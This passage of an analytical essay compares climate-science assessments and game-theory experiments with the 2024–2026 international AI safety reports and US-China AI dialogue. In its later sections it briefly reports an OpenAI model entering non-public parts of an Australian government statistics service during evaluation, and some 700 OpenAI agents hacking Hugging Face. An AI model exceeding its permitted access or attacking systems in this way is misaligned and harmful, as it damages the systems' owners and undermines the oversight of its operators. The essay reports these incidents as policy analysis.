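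The players' incentives explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is 150 and nine players have bought 15 chips each. The tenth player can complete the total for €6 and would lose €15 by refusing. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range raises the chance of avoiding the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05 return, so an expensive chip costs €1 and brings its buyer €0.20. The same chip is worth €2 to the group of ten. Each player therefore wants the group to buy 200 chips but would lose money by buying an expensive one.

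Uncertainty is too great once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips. If the range spans w chips, one more chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which is less than its €1 price when w is above that limit. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with ranges narrower and wider than this. They used 500 students, again in groups of ten with ten groups for each range, but took the results for the narrowest and widest ranges from their earlier study.

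| Chips needed | Width of range | Average bought | Players who kept their pledge | Groups certain to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 117 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 113 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 77 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the second row had a 30 to 80% chance of avoiding the loss. Every group in the third and fourth rows was certain to suffer it. The change between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20 is striking because the average threshold was the same in both.

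This result suggests that better climate science will not produce cooperation by itself. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 represents a large scientific advance, and it raised purchases by about half, but no group reached safety. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the critical concentration of carbon dioxide for the polar ice sheets is between 350 and 550 parts per million. The Global Carbon Project expects an average of 427.7 in 2026, which is already well inside that range.

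*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews experiments in which groups contributed more when they knew that a threshold existed, even if they did not know exactly where it was, than when there was none. It suggests that warning of "dangerous" climate change has therefore helped.

Students playing for a few euros are an imperfect stand-in for states. The students had equal wealth, played the real game once and knew the exact odds. Governments differ enormously in wealth and exposure, they disagree about the odds, and their leaders may have left office before the worst damage arrives. Those differences probably make cooperation harder. But governments also negotiate for decades and can threaten each other's trade, which should make it easier. In other experiments, groups coped better with uncertainty when some players signaled early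 that they would share the burden, and governments can do the same.

The samples are also small, because each version had only ten groups and players in a group influence each other. The experiments are most convincing as a check on the theory, which predicted the collapse from the payoffs alone. But Barrett and Dannenberg chose those payoffs, and nobody has measured where the dividing line lies for the real climate or whether avoiding a threshold would be as cheap for countries as it was for the students.

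### Doubt at home

Interests also differ within each country. Cutting emissions costs some industries a great deal, while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone else. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, observes that fossil fuel producers can pass those costs on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy altogether.

Some producers also funded efforts to cast doubt on the science. In the 1990s the Global Climate Coalition, which represented American oil, coal and car companies among others, told the public that the role of greenhouse gases in climate change was unproven. Its own technical advisers had written in 1995 that the basic science was "well established and cannot be denied". In 1998 a team convened by the American Petroleum Institute drew up a plan that defined victory as average citizens recognizing uncertainties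 in climate science. Such campaigns could succeed without persuading the IPCC, as long as voters and politicians thought the science was still in dispute.

Uncertainty about warming was a poor reason to delay cutting emissions. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, show that greater uncertainty raises the expected damage if each extra degree does more harm than the last. If damage is the square of the warming, for example, a guaranteed 3°C does damage of 9, while an even chance of 2°C or 4°C does 10 on average. In the chip game, though, uncertainty also weakened each player's reason to contribute. Uncertainty can therefore strengthen the case for collective action while making each country less willing to go first.

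Organised doubt probably mattered most in the United States. The Bush administration's approval of the IPCC's wording in 2007 showed that a government can accept a finding abroad without acting on it at home. The United States has since joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice. The science changed very little between those decisions, but the president's party changed each time. Even if each administration were sincere, other governments would have good reason to doubt that the next one would keep its predecessor's promises.

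The direct effect of the latest American exit seems small. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that adds up the effects of national policies, estimates in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) that removing the American targets raises projected warming in 2100 by 0.06 to 0.07°C. Domestic doubt about the science cannot explain the rest of the gap between promised cuts and the 1.5°C goal. European leaders have accepted the science for decades, and China's leaders do not publicly dispute it, yet neither has promised cuts that match the goal.

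### Why ozone was different

The ozone treaty suggests that governments can reach an agreement before the science is settled. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine that destroys the ozone layer. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, but researchers had not established its cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Six months later, in March 1988, an international review reported that ozone over much of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3% since 1969.

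Formal negotiations on the Montreal Protocol took just nine months, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). The treaty committed industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, recalled in testimony that the Senate, which later voted 95 to 0 for Byrd–Hagel, approved the treaty unanimously.

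The difference in costs and benefits was enormous. Sunstein (2008), a legal scholar, used it to explain why Montreal succeeded and Kyoto did not. The ozone figures below come from the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1988, and the Kyoto figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer:

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
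| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $170 |
| The same ozone cuts by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $65 |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion | 4 cents |

The second row matters most. In the five-country game, a cut costs 3 and returns 1 to the country that makes it. For ozone, the United States expected to get back about 65 times its costs even if no other country acted, so it had no reason to free ride. Most of the benefit came from avoiding skin cancer deaths over more than a century, and any price put on those deaths is rough. Even if the agency had overestimated the benefit 60-fold, the cuts would still have been worth their cost. The Kyoto estimate is outdated, because many economists now expect much more damage from warming, but it is still a fair guide to what American officials were hearing at the time.

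Britain is a good test of this explanation. Orszag and Dinan (2011) summarize Sunstein's comparison, in which the United States led on ozone and resisted limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain did roughly the opposite. Sunstein attributes this reversal to what each government expected to gain and lose at home. Each country should have taken similar positions on both problems if respect for science had been decisive.

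Substitutes for CFCs were also only a few years away. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In 1988, days after the review of ozone losses, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Because the treaty cost little, the dispute over who should pay for it was also inexpensive to settle. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members set up a fund to cover their costs.

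Members of the treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. In the five-country game, refusing to cut saves a country 2. If each country that cuts also imposes a trade penalty of 0.75 on each country that does not, then with four members, the fifth country faces a total penalty of 3 and does better to join. With two members, a third country faces a total penalty of 1.5 and stays out. Such penalties therefore work once enough countries have joined. In keeping with this, the protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries representing two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

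Joint assessment did help with ozone, mostly after governments had decided to act. The Montreal Protocol required regular scientific reviews, and as the evidence grew worse, members replaced the original 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out. They could respond quickly to new findings because they already had a treaty and their companies had substitutes to sell.

### What did change

Climate assessments still seem to have changed some expectations. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the UN Environment Programme projected about 3 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. Its latest estimate is 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C under current pledges, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Climate Action Tracker estimates 2.7°C under current policies, 2.1°C if governments also meet their long-term targets,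 and 1.9°C if they carry out everything they have announced.

Most of that improvement is several years old. Climate Action Tracker says collective action has stalled for five years in a row. *World goes over climate cliff* (Beament, 2026) notes that the tracker's figure for current policies is slightly worse than last year's 2.6°C and the same as in 2021 to 2024.

The two largest emitters also changed their positions. In November 2014, Presidents Obama and Xi jointly announced that the United States would cut emissions by 26 to 28% from 2005 levels by 2025 and that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. China had not previously set a date for a peak. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) describes a common view that the deal was meant to spur less motivated countries before the Paris talks. At Glasgow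 in 2021, the two governments said in a joint declaration that they were "alarmed" by reports including the IPCC's latest review of the physical science.

Rivals rarely cite the same assessment in a joint text, but governments can express alarm without committing to anything. The 2014 targets are better evidence of the assessments' influence because missing them would be embarrassing. Even so, China had other motives, including severe air pollution in its cities, dependence on imported oil and a wish to dominate new industries. The assessments gave both governments a shared account of the problem, which probably made the announcement easier without being the main reason for it.

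Falling prices are a more likely cause of the recent progress. The cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by around 90% between 2010 and 2023. Since the Paris Agreement, solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, according to the UN summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). In the game, if a technology lowers the cost of a cut from 3 to 0.9, a country benefits from cutting even when it acts alone. No treaty is then necessary, as with the American ozone cuts.

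Progress on emissions has been concentrated in electricity and cars, which suggests that governments are responding mainly to prices. If they were responding mainly to the science, emissions should also be falling where cuts are still expensive or awkward. The Global Carbon Project estimates that solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in world energy demand, and that half of the emissions they avoid are in China. But Climate Action Tracker reports that methane emissions rose by 3.5% between 2020 and 2023, although scientists have long identified methane as a target for quick cuts.

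Solar prices fell partly because Germany paid generously for solar power from 2000, when it was very expensive, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to serve that market and others. German governments had industrial and anti-nuclear motives, but concern about the climate was one reason voters accepted the cost. Assessments may therefore have influenced emissions mostly indirectly, by helping to persuade a few countries to subsidize technologies that later appealed to governments with little interest in the IPCC. The UN summary also reports evidence that climate policies themselves reduce emissions, so falling prices are not the only cause of reductions.

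Total greenhouse gas emissions have grown by about 0.8% a year since 2016, compared with 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, with declines of 0.9% in China and 1.3% in the United States and a rise of 4.4% in India. The fall may not last, because part of it comes from the conflict in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies. Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, will still rise slightly, to 43.3 billion tonnes.

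At Antalya, about 80 countries endorsed a target of getting 35% of the energy they consume from electricity by 2035, but the full conference could not agree on a sentence about fossil fuels.

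## The international AI assessments, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, which the United States and China attended. The British government then commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Both bodies review existing research, as the IPCC does, but governments do not approve the wording of their reports.

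### Advisers who cannot block a sentence

Each edition of the Safety Report is timed to come out shortly before an international AI summit. An interim edition came out in May 2024, before a summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before a summit in France, according to *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, a page from Britain's science department (DSIT). The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before a summit in India.

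More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). More than 30 countries and international organizations, including China, nominated members of an advisory panel. Australia's adviser was Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The advisers "provided technical feedback only", according to the *Second Key Update* (2025), one of the report's shorter supplements. Bengio and the writers decide what the report includes. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat, so the British government can follow the work more closely than other governments can, but it doesn't control the text.

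An adviser who dislikes a sentence can argue against it but cannot stop the writers from publishing it. The writers can therefore include findings that the most reluctant government would have weakened, and finish within about a year. But no government has committed itself to any particular sentence, so China's backing of the 2026 edition is a much weaker commitment than approving an IPCC summary line by line.

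The writers finished the first full edition in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced far better test results from a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them. Even a year between editions proved too long, so in October and November 2025 the team issued two short updates, one on new capabilities and their risks and one on safeguards and risk management.

### Forty members and no veto

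The General Assembly established the UN panel through resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The panel must report every year, and its first members serve until February 2029 (Minkara, 2026).

Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, describes the argument over how much influence governments should have over the panel. Oweke negotiated for 134 developing countries, which wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel and more say over who joined it. Richer countries fiercely opposed any such channel. In the 1980s, by contrast, the United States insisted on bringing governments into climate assessment. Developing countries have been more consistent, since they also distrusted climate assessments that excluded their officials.

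The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could change a report's wording, but only with a two-thirds majority for each amendment, so no single member could block a sentence. Governments instead passed a vague resolution that left the panel to write most of its own rules.

In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, with the United States voting against. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists members of 37 nationalities, including two Americans, two Chinese, a Russian, an Iranian and an Israeli. All serve in a personal capacity and represent no government or employer.

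The panel's members met in Madrid in April, wrote the preliminary report in about six weeks and released it on 1 July. Days later the UN brought together all 193 member states in Geneva to discuss AI governance, with the report as background, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The panel will publish its first full report in 2027.

Seven working groups drafted the text, and every member could read every group's drafts. Each member could refuse to endorse the finished report, though none did. If one had, the report would have stated the disagreement at the end, but no member could veto what the majority wanted to say, as Bengio explained to the General Assembly in June (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

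Ressa warned the same meeting that because 40 people had to agree, the result was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. That is encouraging, because at Geneva in 1959 every scientist's technical position had matched his nationality. But the Geneva scientists spoke for their governments, on a question that would determine how many foreign inspectors entered the Soviet Union. The panel's members speak only for themselves, and the resolution bars them from studying military AI. They never had to agree on which country is ahead in military AI or how much a lead would be worth, the questions on which Washington's and Beijing's strategic expectations most depend.

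### Trends without odds

Both bodies describe rapid progress. The 2026 Safety Report's summary, which a law blog reposted as *AI Safety* (2026), says that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. (An agent is an AI system that plans and acts toward a goal by itself.) The United Nations report adds test scores up to May 2026:

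| Test | Earlier best score | Best score by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 very hard questions | 8%, 16 months earlier | 45% |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science | 36% in 2023 | about 95% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 19% in January 2025 | 88% |

The UN panel also cites a finding that the length of the software tasks leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If a system can handle a one-hour task today, in two years it would handle tasks of about 11 hours if the length doubled every seven months, or 64 hours, more than a week and a half of work, if it doubled every four. The Safety Report's figures imply that task length at least tripled in one year, which means it doubled every seven and a half months or less.

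Neither body says how likely it is that such trends will continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats three paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research. The report assigns no probability to any of them. The UN panel divides the future into three stages:

| Stage | What the UN panel expects |
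|---|---|
| Short term | Larger models and early agents doing real-world tasks |
| Medium term | Systems that reason about causes, and coordinated networks of agents |
| Long term | Self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology" |

The panel gives no dates for these stages. The medium term could mean 2028 or 2040, so the forecast is almost impossible to disprove. Bengio told the General Assembly that the report discusses self-improving AI only briefly and that the subject deserves more.

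The panel comes closest to giving a numerical forecast when it discusses the economy. It cites one estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, by less than 1% over ten years. Other estimates put the GDP gain at 5 to 7% over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output grows roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters. The economists' median forecast for US productivity growth was 1.2% a year up to 2030, or about 2% if AI advances rapidly.

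Most of the disagreement in that survey remained when the respondents all assumed the same pace of AI progress, because they differed mainly over how the economy would absorb AI.

The two bodies also handle disagreement differently. The 2025 Safety Report described a split among experts over whether people might lose control of AI within the next several years. Some thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The UN panel states that its text represents "a broad consensus" and that members need not endorse every point, but it does not say which points they disputed or how far apart they were. It does list subjects on which it lacks the evidence to draw confident conclusions yet, including the effect of AI on jobs and how far AI raises the risk that terrorists or other non-state groups will cause a pandemic.

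### The evidence dilemma

Both bodies warn governments of an "evidence dilemma". If governments act before the evidence is clear, they may adopt safeguards that prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait, harm may occur before they act. Studies take months or years, and companies release new systems without waiting for the results.

Suppose a safeguard costs 3 and prevents a loss of 20 if a danger is real. A government can pay for it now, or wait for clear evidence and pay only if the danger proves real. By then, however, the safeguard has a 50% chance of failing. Acting now costs 3 for certain. If p is the probability that the danger is real, waiting costs p × (3 + 0.5 × 20) on average, or 13p. Acting now is therefore cheaper once p exceeds 3/13, or about 23%. That threshold depends heavily on how much protection the government loses by waiting:

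| Chance that a late safeguard fails | Acting now is cheaper if the danger is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 0% | never cheaper |
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 90% | 14% |

A government can thus have good reason to act against a danger that is probably not real. But it needs at least a rough estimate of how likely the danger is and how likely a late response is to fail. Neither body gives these estimates for the gravest risks. In a statement that the United Nations (2026) issued with the preliminary report, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This doesn't indicate how likely such harm is, since it would be true whether the chance were one in a thousand or one in two.

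This matters especially for rivals. In the 50% case, a government that puts the danger at 30% will want limits on AI now, while one that puts it at 15% will prefer to wait. Both can accept every sentence of the preliminary report and still disagree as much as before. The experts could fairly reply that a single number would hide how much they disagree, but the phrase "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" hides their disagreement just as much.

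### Faster and looser than the IPCC

The two AI bodies borrowed the IPCC's rule that an assessment should inform policy without prescribing it. They differ from the IPCC in most other respects:

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and effects of AI, except military uses |
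| Who controls the text | Authors write the chapters, and governments approve the summary | The chair and the writers | The 40 members |
| What governments do | Set the scope, nominate authors, review drafts and approve the summary | Nominate advisers | Appoint members and question the co-chairs up to twice a year |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | About one year | One year |
| Shorter publications | Special reports | Updates | Briefs on single topics |
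| Right to company data | None, and seldom needs it | None | None |

The last row may matter most. Climate scientists can measure the air without an oil company's permission, but private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. The United Nations report says that even government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Examining a model's internal activity while it answers is a promising way to check its honesty, but outsiders can do this with a closed model only if its developer gives them access. The two bodies therefore depend heavily on what the companies have published when reviewing the most advanced systems.

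Much of the preliminary report's account of AI and cybersecurity comes from Anthropic's own description of what its model Mythos could do. The panel partly makes up for this by also citing Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after it began using advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mozilla's programmers had to find and repair real flaws, so their count is more convincing than a developer's test score.

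The UN panel's speed also led to errors. The panel had six weeks to write and no time for outside review on the IPCC's scale. It calls Mozilla's increase a "1,000% surge", although its own figures imply at least 1,300%. Its summary compares today's jobs with those of 1945, while the main text uses 1940. More seriously, the main text attributes the survey's 1.2% annual productivity growth to AI, while a footnote describes it as growth from all causes. Outside reviewers would probably have caught these errors, and Bengio has said that the panel may begin consulting outside experts.

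### Is the UN panel independent?

At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres called the panel "the first global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). A week later, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) replied that the panel had not shown its independence and that the public has to take it on trust. They do not accuse the panel of bias.

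Money is one of their concerns. The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology industry. It does not say how much each gave or on what conditions, and it publishes no declarations of members' interests. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* names two of them, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft.

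Ressa had told the General Assembly in June that members disclose conflicts of interest continually and that the panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents. The rules are sensible, but outsiders cannot check whether members follow them. The IPCC also keeps individual declarations confidential, so Tucker and colleagues are asking for more openness than the IPCC offers. But the IPCC has a standing committee to review them, and the critics want the UN panel to set one up as well.

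Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments filter the panel's findings. Bengio's description of the sign-off suggests that they largely don't, since it includes no stage at which governments approve the text, and the panel says it had full discretion over the content. Governments do have influence earlier, when they appoint the members.

Critics also say that the report emphasizes the most advanced AI and catastrophic risks, reflecting the interests of some prominent members, and covers the harms of existing systems much more thinly. This seems overstated, since the report has long passages on sexual deepfakes, children's safety, chatbots that encourage suicidal users, and languages that AI serves badly. But the critics are right that the panel never explains how it chose its priorities.

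Their best point concerns evidence. The panel warns that developers largely design the safety tests of their own systems, yet it relies on developers' results without explaining how it allows for that. Tucker and colleagues want it to publish its methods, show where members disagree and use standard terms for confidence, as the IPCC does. These changes would help rival governments too, because each could see which findings its own nationals had doubted. (Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so this is criticism from someone who wanted it to exist.)

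The UN's own policy advice is a further complication, because a government that dislikes the advice could easily hold it against the panel's science. The panel makes no recommendations because Bengio believes they would politicize its work. When a reporter at the launch asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release, both co-chairs said that this was not their role. Minutes earlier, however, Guterres had presented the findings with the message "do not wait", according to UN Transcripts.

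### Two reports with the same chair

The British delegate asked the co-chairs in June how they would avoid duplicating the Safety Report. Ressa answered that the panel had treated it as an important source and relied on its synthesis of AI's effects and risks. That saves work, but it makes the two bodies' agreement weaker evidence than it appears. They share a chair, many studies and the phrase "evidence dilemma", which the panel took from the Safety Report. Nuclear winter research had a similar weakness when the same few specialists worked on study after study.

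Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis had argued in 2024, before the UN panel existed, for several complementary reports instead of one. The case for this is good. A body that has to satisfy 193 countries will spend much of its time on development, languages and access to technology, as most of the delegates who spoke in June wanted. A smaller team can follow the most advanced models more closely. With two reports, a government that rejects one may also still read the other. But each can serve as a check on the other only if different people weigh the evidence, and Bengio currently has a leading role in both.

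### The missing American endorsement

The United States supported the 2025 Safety Report but declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed. The 2025 edition came out nine days after President Trump took office, so nearly all American participation in it took place under President Biden. The UN vote came less than two weeks after the 2026 edition. The two decisions suggest that the new administration objected to international assessment of AI more than to any particular finding, because the UN panel had not yet written anything.

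American scientists still take part. But according to the United Nations report, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Ressa said at the launch that leaving out recommendations makes the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Even if it does, no government can use the report to hold the United States to findings it never endorsed.

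China's support is also weaker evidence of agreement with the panel than it looks. Its delegate welcomed the panel in June, while no American spoke. Most of the delegate's statement was about access to technology. The delegate warned against an AI "iron curtain", urged countries to share AI knowledge and open-source technology, and asked for practical recommendations on AI development, which the panel has ruled out making. A government could want all of that without accepting anything the panel says about losing control of AI. Russia's delegate made similar complaints about unequal access, but also asked how people could keep control of AI as models begin to improve themselves. Bengio replied that scientists do not yet have an answer.

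## What Washington and Beijing did as the AI assessments appeared

When the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, the American and Chinese governments had not held a dedicated meeting on AI for almost two years. By late September they had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

The two countries had tried AI talks once before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted toward politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw those talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, much as it had seen climate talks,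 while the United States treated them as a matter of national security. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached before the new talks. The Geneva channel lapsed when President Trump took office.

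### From Beijing to Washington

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. In May, officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. The article, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), also quotes someone who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the earlier dialogue. This person said the administration had shown little interest, but that had "all changed in the past few weeks".

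Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers beef, Boeing aircraft and rare earths but does not mention AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said separately that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue".

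The first session took place in New York in September, as part of trade talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

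Xi came to the White House a few days later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government then published:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
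| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", a term that elsewhere means AI far beyond human ability, so the American name for the talks does not limit them to such systems. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term. Beijing said it respected Trump's choice but kept writing "AI".

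Otherwise the two texts match almost word for word, and neither explains what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It also reports that in June, during training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing could easily mistake the intrusion for espionage. The channel would help only if the company told Washington promptly, Washington decided to pass the warning on, and someone in Beijing answered. Earlier lines of communication have been unreliable. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

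### Shenzhen

Bessent described a more ambitious agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither subject.

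Exchanging methods is a modest step, because a government can explain how it tests models without revealing how its own models scored. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended such exchanges in July, arguing that neither side should make its safety measures depend on concessions from the other. But the American system for testing models before release was new and voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before a release, and Brookings notes that the order does not directly mention testing.

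On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The accounts of the meeting itself differ:

- Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the report from China's state news agency, has Xi asking both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and Trump calling for cooperation on super intelligence.
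- Trump told NBC that the leaders favored at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent said they had agreed that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

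The most specific commitment would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other major military operations. Its only public source is an American official, since the Chinese report does not mention military decisions.

It is unclear whether the promised November session of the AI dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Neither the Chinese report on Shenzhen nor the account of Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions a session or an exchange of testing methods. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the session, since Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

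### What moved the two governments

The timing suggests that Mythos did more than the assessments to prompt talks. There was no sign of new talks in the nine weeks between the Safety Report and the Mythos announcement. Within five weeks of the announcement, officials were discussing an emergency channel. The UN panel's report came out in July, after the leaders had agreed to a dialogue. Later incidents may have added urgency, especially the July attack in which some 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but the White House had raised the idea of a channel in May.

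The Safety Report could still have helped officials understand Mythos when it appeared, but there is no public sign that it did. The sentences that established the dialogue and the channel cite no scientific assessment, and neither does the Chinese report on Shenzhen, although the same two governments cited the IPCC in their joint climate declaration of 2021. The omission is only weak evidence that the Safety Report didn't help, because summit statements are short and Washington was unlikely to cite a report it had declined to back.

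The two governments moved just as far on subjects for which they had no such assessment. Their meetings in 2026 also produced a Board of Trade and a plan to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each country. In September they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A general thaw would therefore explain the AI talks at least as well as the reports do. The thaw may also have contributed alongside Mythos, although in that case officials named the model as a reason for talking.

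The best evidence for the reports' influence comes from a private discussion that Brookings helped convene on 23 July. Participants saw growing agreement on AI risks across international forums and attributed it partly to the two assessments, which cover many of the same dangers, including cyberattacks, biological threats and job losses. They also said the Safety Report's division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks appears in Chinese AI law and is prompting work to track those risks.

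If so, the report has influenced what Chinese officials monitor, which is a more substantial effect than praise at a summit. But the published summary names neither the speakers nor the law, so outsiders cannot check whether the Chinese categories came from the report or both drew on earlier work. The participants disagreed about what would make Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risks seriously. Some thought it would take evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Others thought recent American actions and new models were already changing minds. Neither group pointed to a scientific report as the likely cause.

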